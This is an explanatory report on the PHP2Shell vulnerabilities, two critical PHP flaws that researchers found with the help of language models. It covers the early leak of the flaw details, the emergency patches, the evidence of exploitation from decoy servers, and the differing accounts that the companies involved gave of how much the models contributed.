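CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. On 26 October 2026 it added two flaws that researchers had found with the help of language models. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, are memory-safety bugs in PHP, the programming language that WordPress and a large share of the world's websites run on.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Some weeks later, researchers at Google's security company Wiz independently found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a Wiz tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, so a model can help people find a critical flaw even if it can't break into a hardened network by itself.

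People did a substantial part of the work. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. OpenAI put more emphasis on what its technology had achieved. Each company's account favours what that company sells, and neither measures how much the researchers could have done without the models.

PHP's developers scored both flaws 9.2, or critical, under CVSS 4.0. An attacker needs no account. The danger is greatest where PHP runs inside the Apache web server, because a request can trigger the flaw before any of the website's own code runs, so the website's developers could not prevent an attack by checking inputs carefully. Wiz's statement that 70% of the internet was affected reflects how widely PHP is used, and an attack would not necessarily work on every server that runs it.

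Alspach (2026) explains in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the developers had planned to release the fix together with the details, but the details leaked early. Some organisations took their websites offline while they waited, and PHP released emergency patches on 21 October. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out.

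Attempted attacks often fail, and on 22 October officials in several countries still knew of no confirmed break-ins. Two days later, evidence from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, showed that the exploit worked outside a laboratory. Attackers ran 35 commands on the decoys and tried to contact outside servers, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*.

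The evidence from the decoys did not show how well the attack works on ordinary websites. Karimi warned that the decoys used an unusual configuration that favours the attack. The evidence also matches only one of the two flaws. CISA listed both but did not describe its evidence or name any victims. The Israeli security company Dream separately claimed that a chain of exploits had given full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government.

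OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif found the first flaw in August, before the earliest known attack attempts in mid-October, which supports that claim. But the patch arrived four days after those attempts began.
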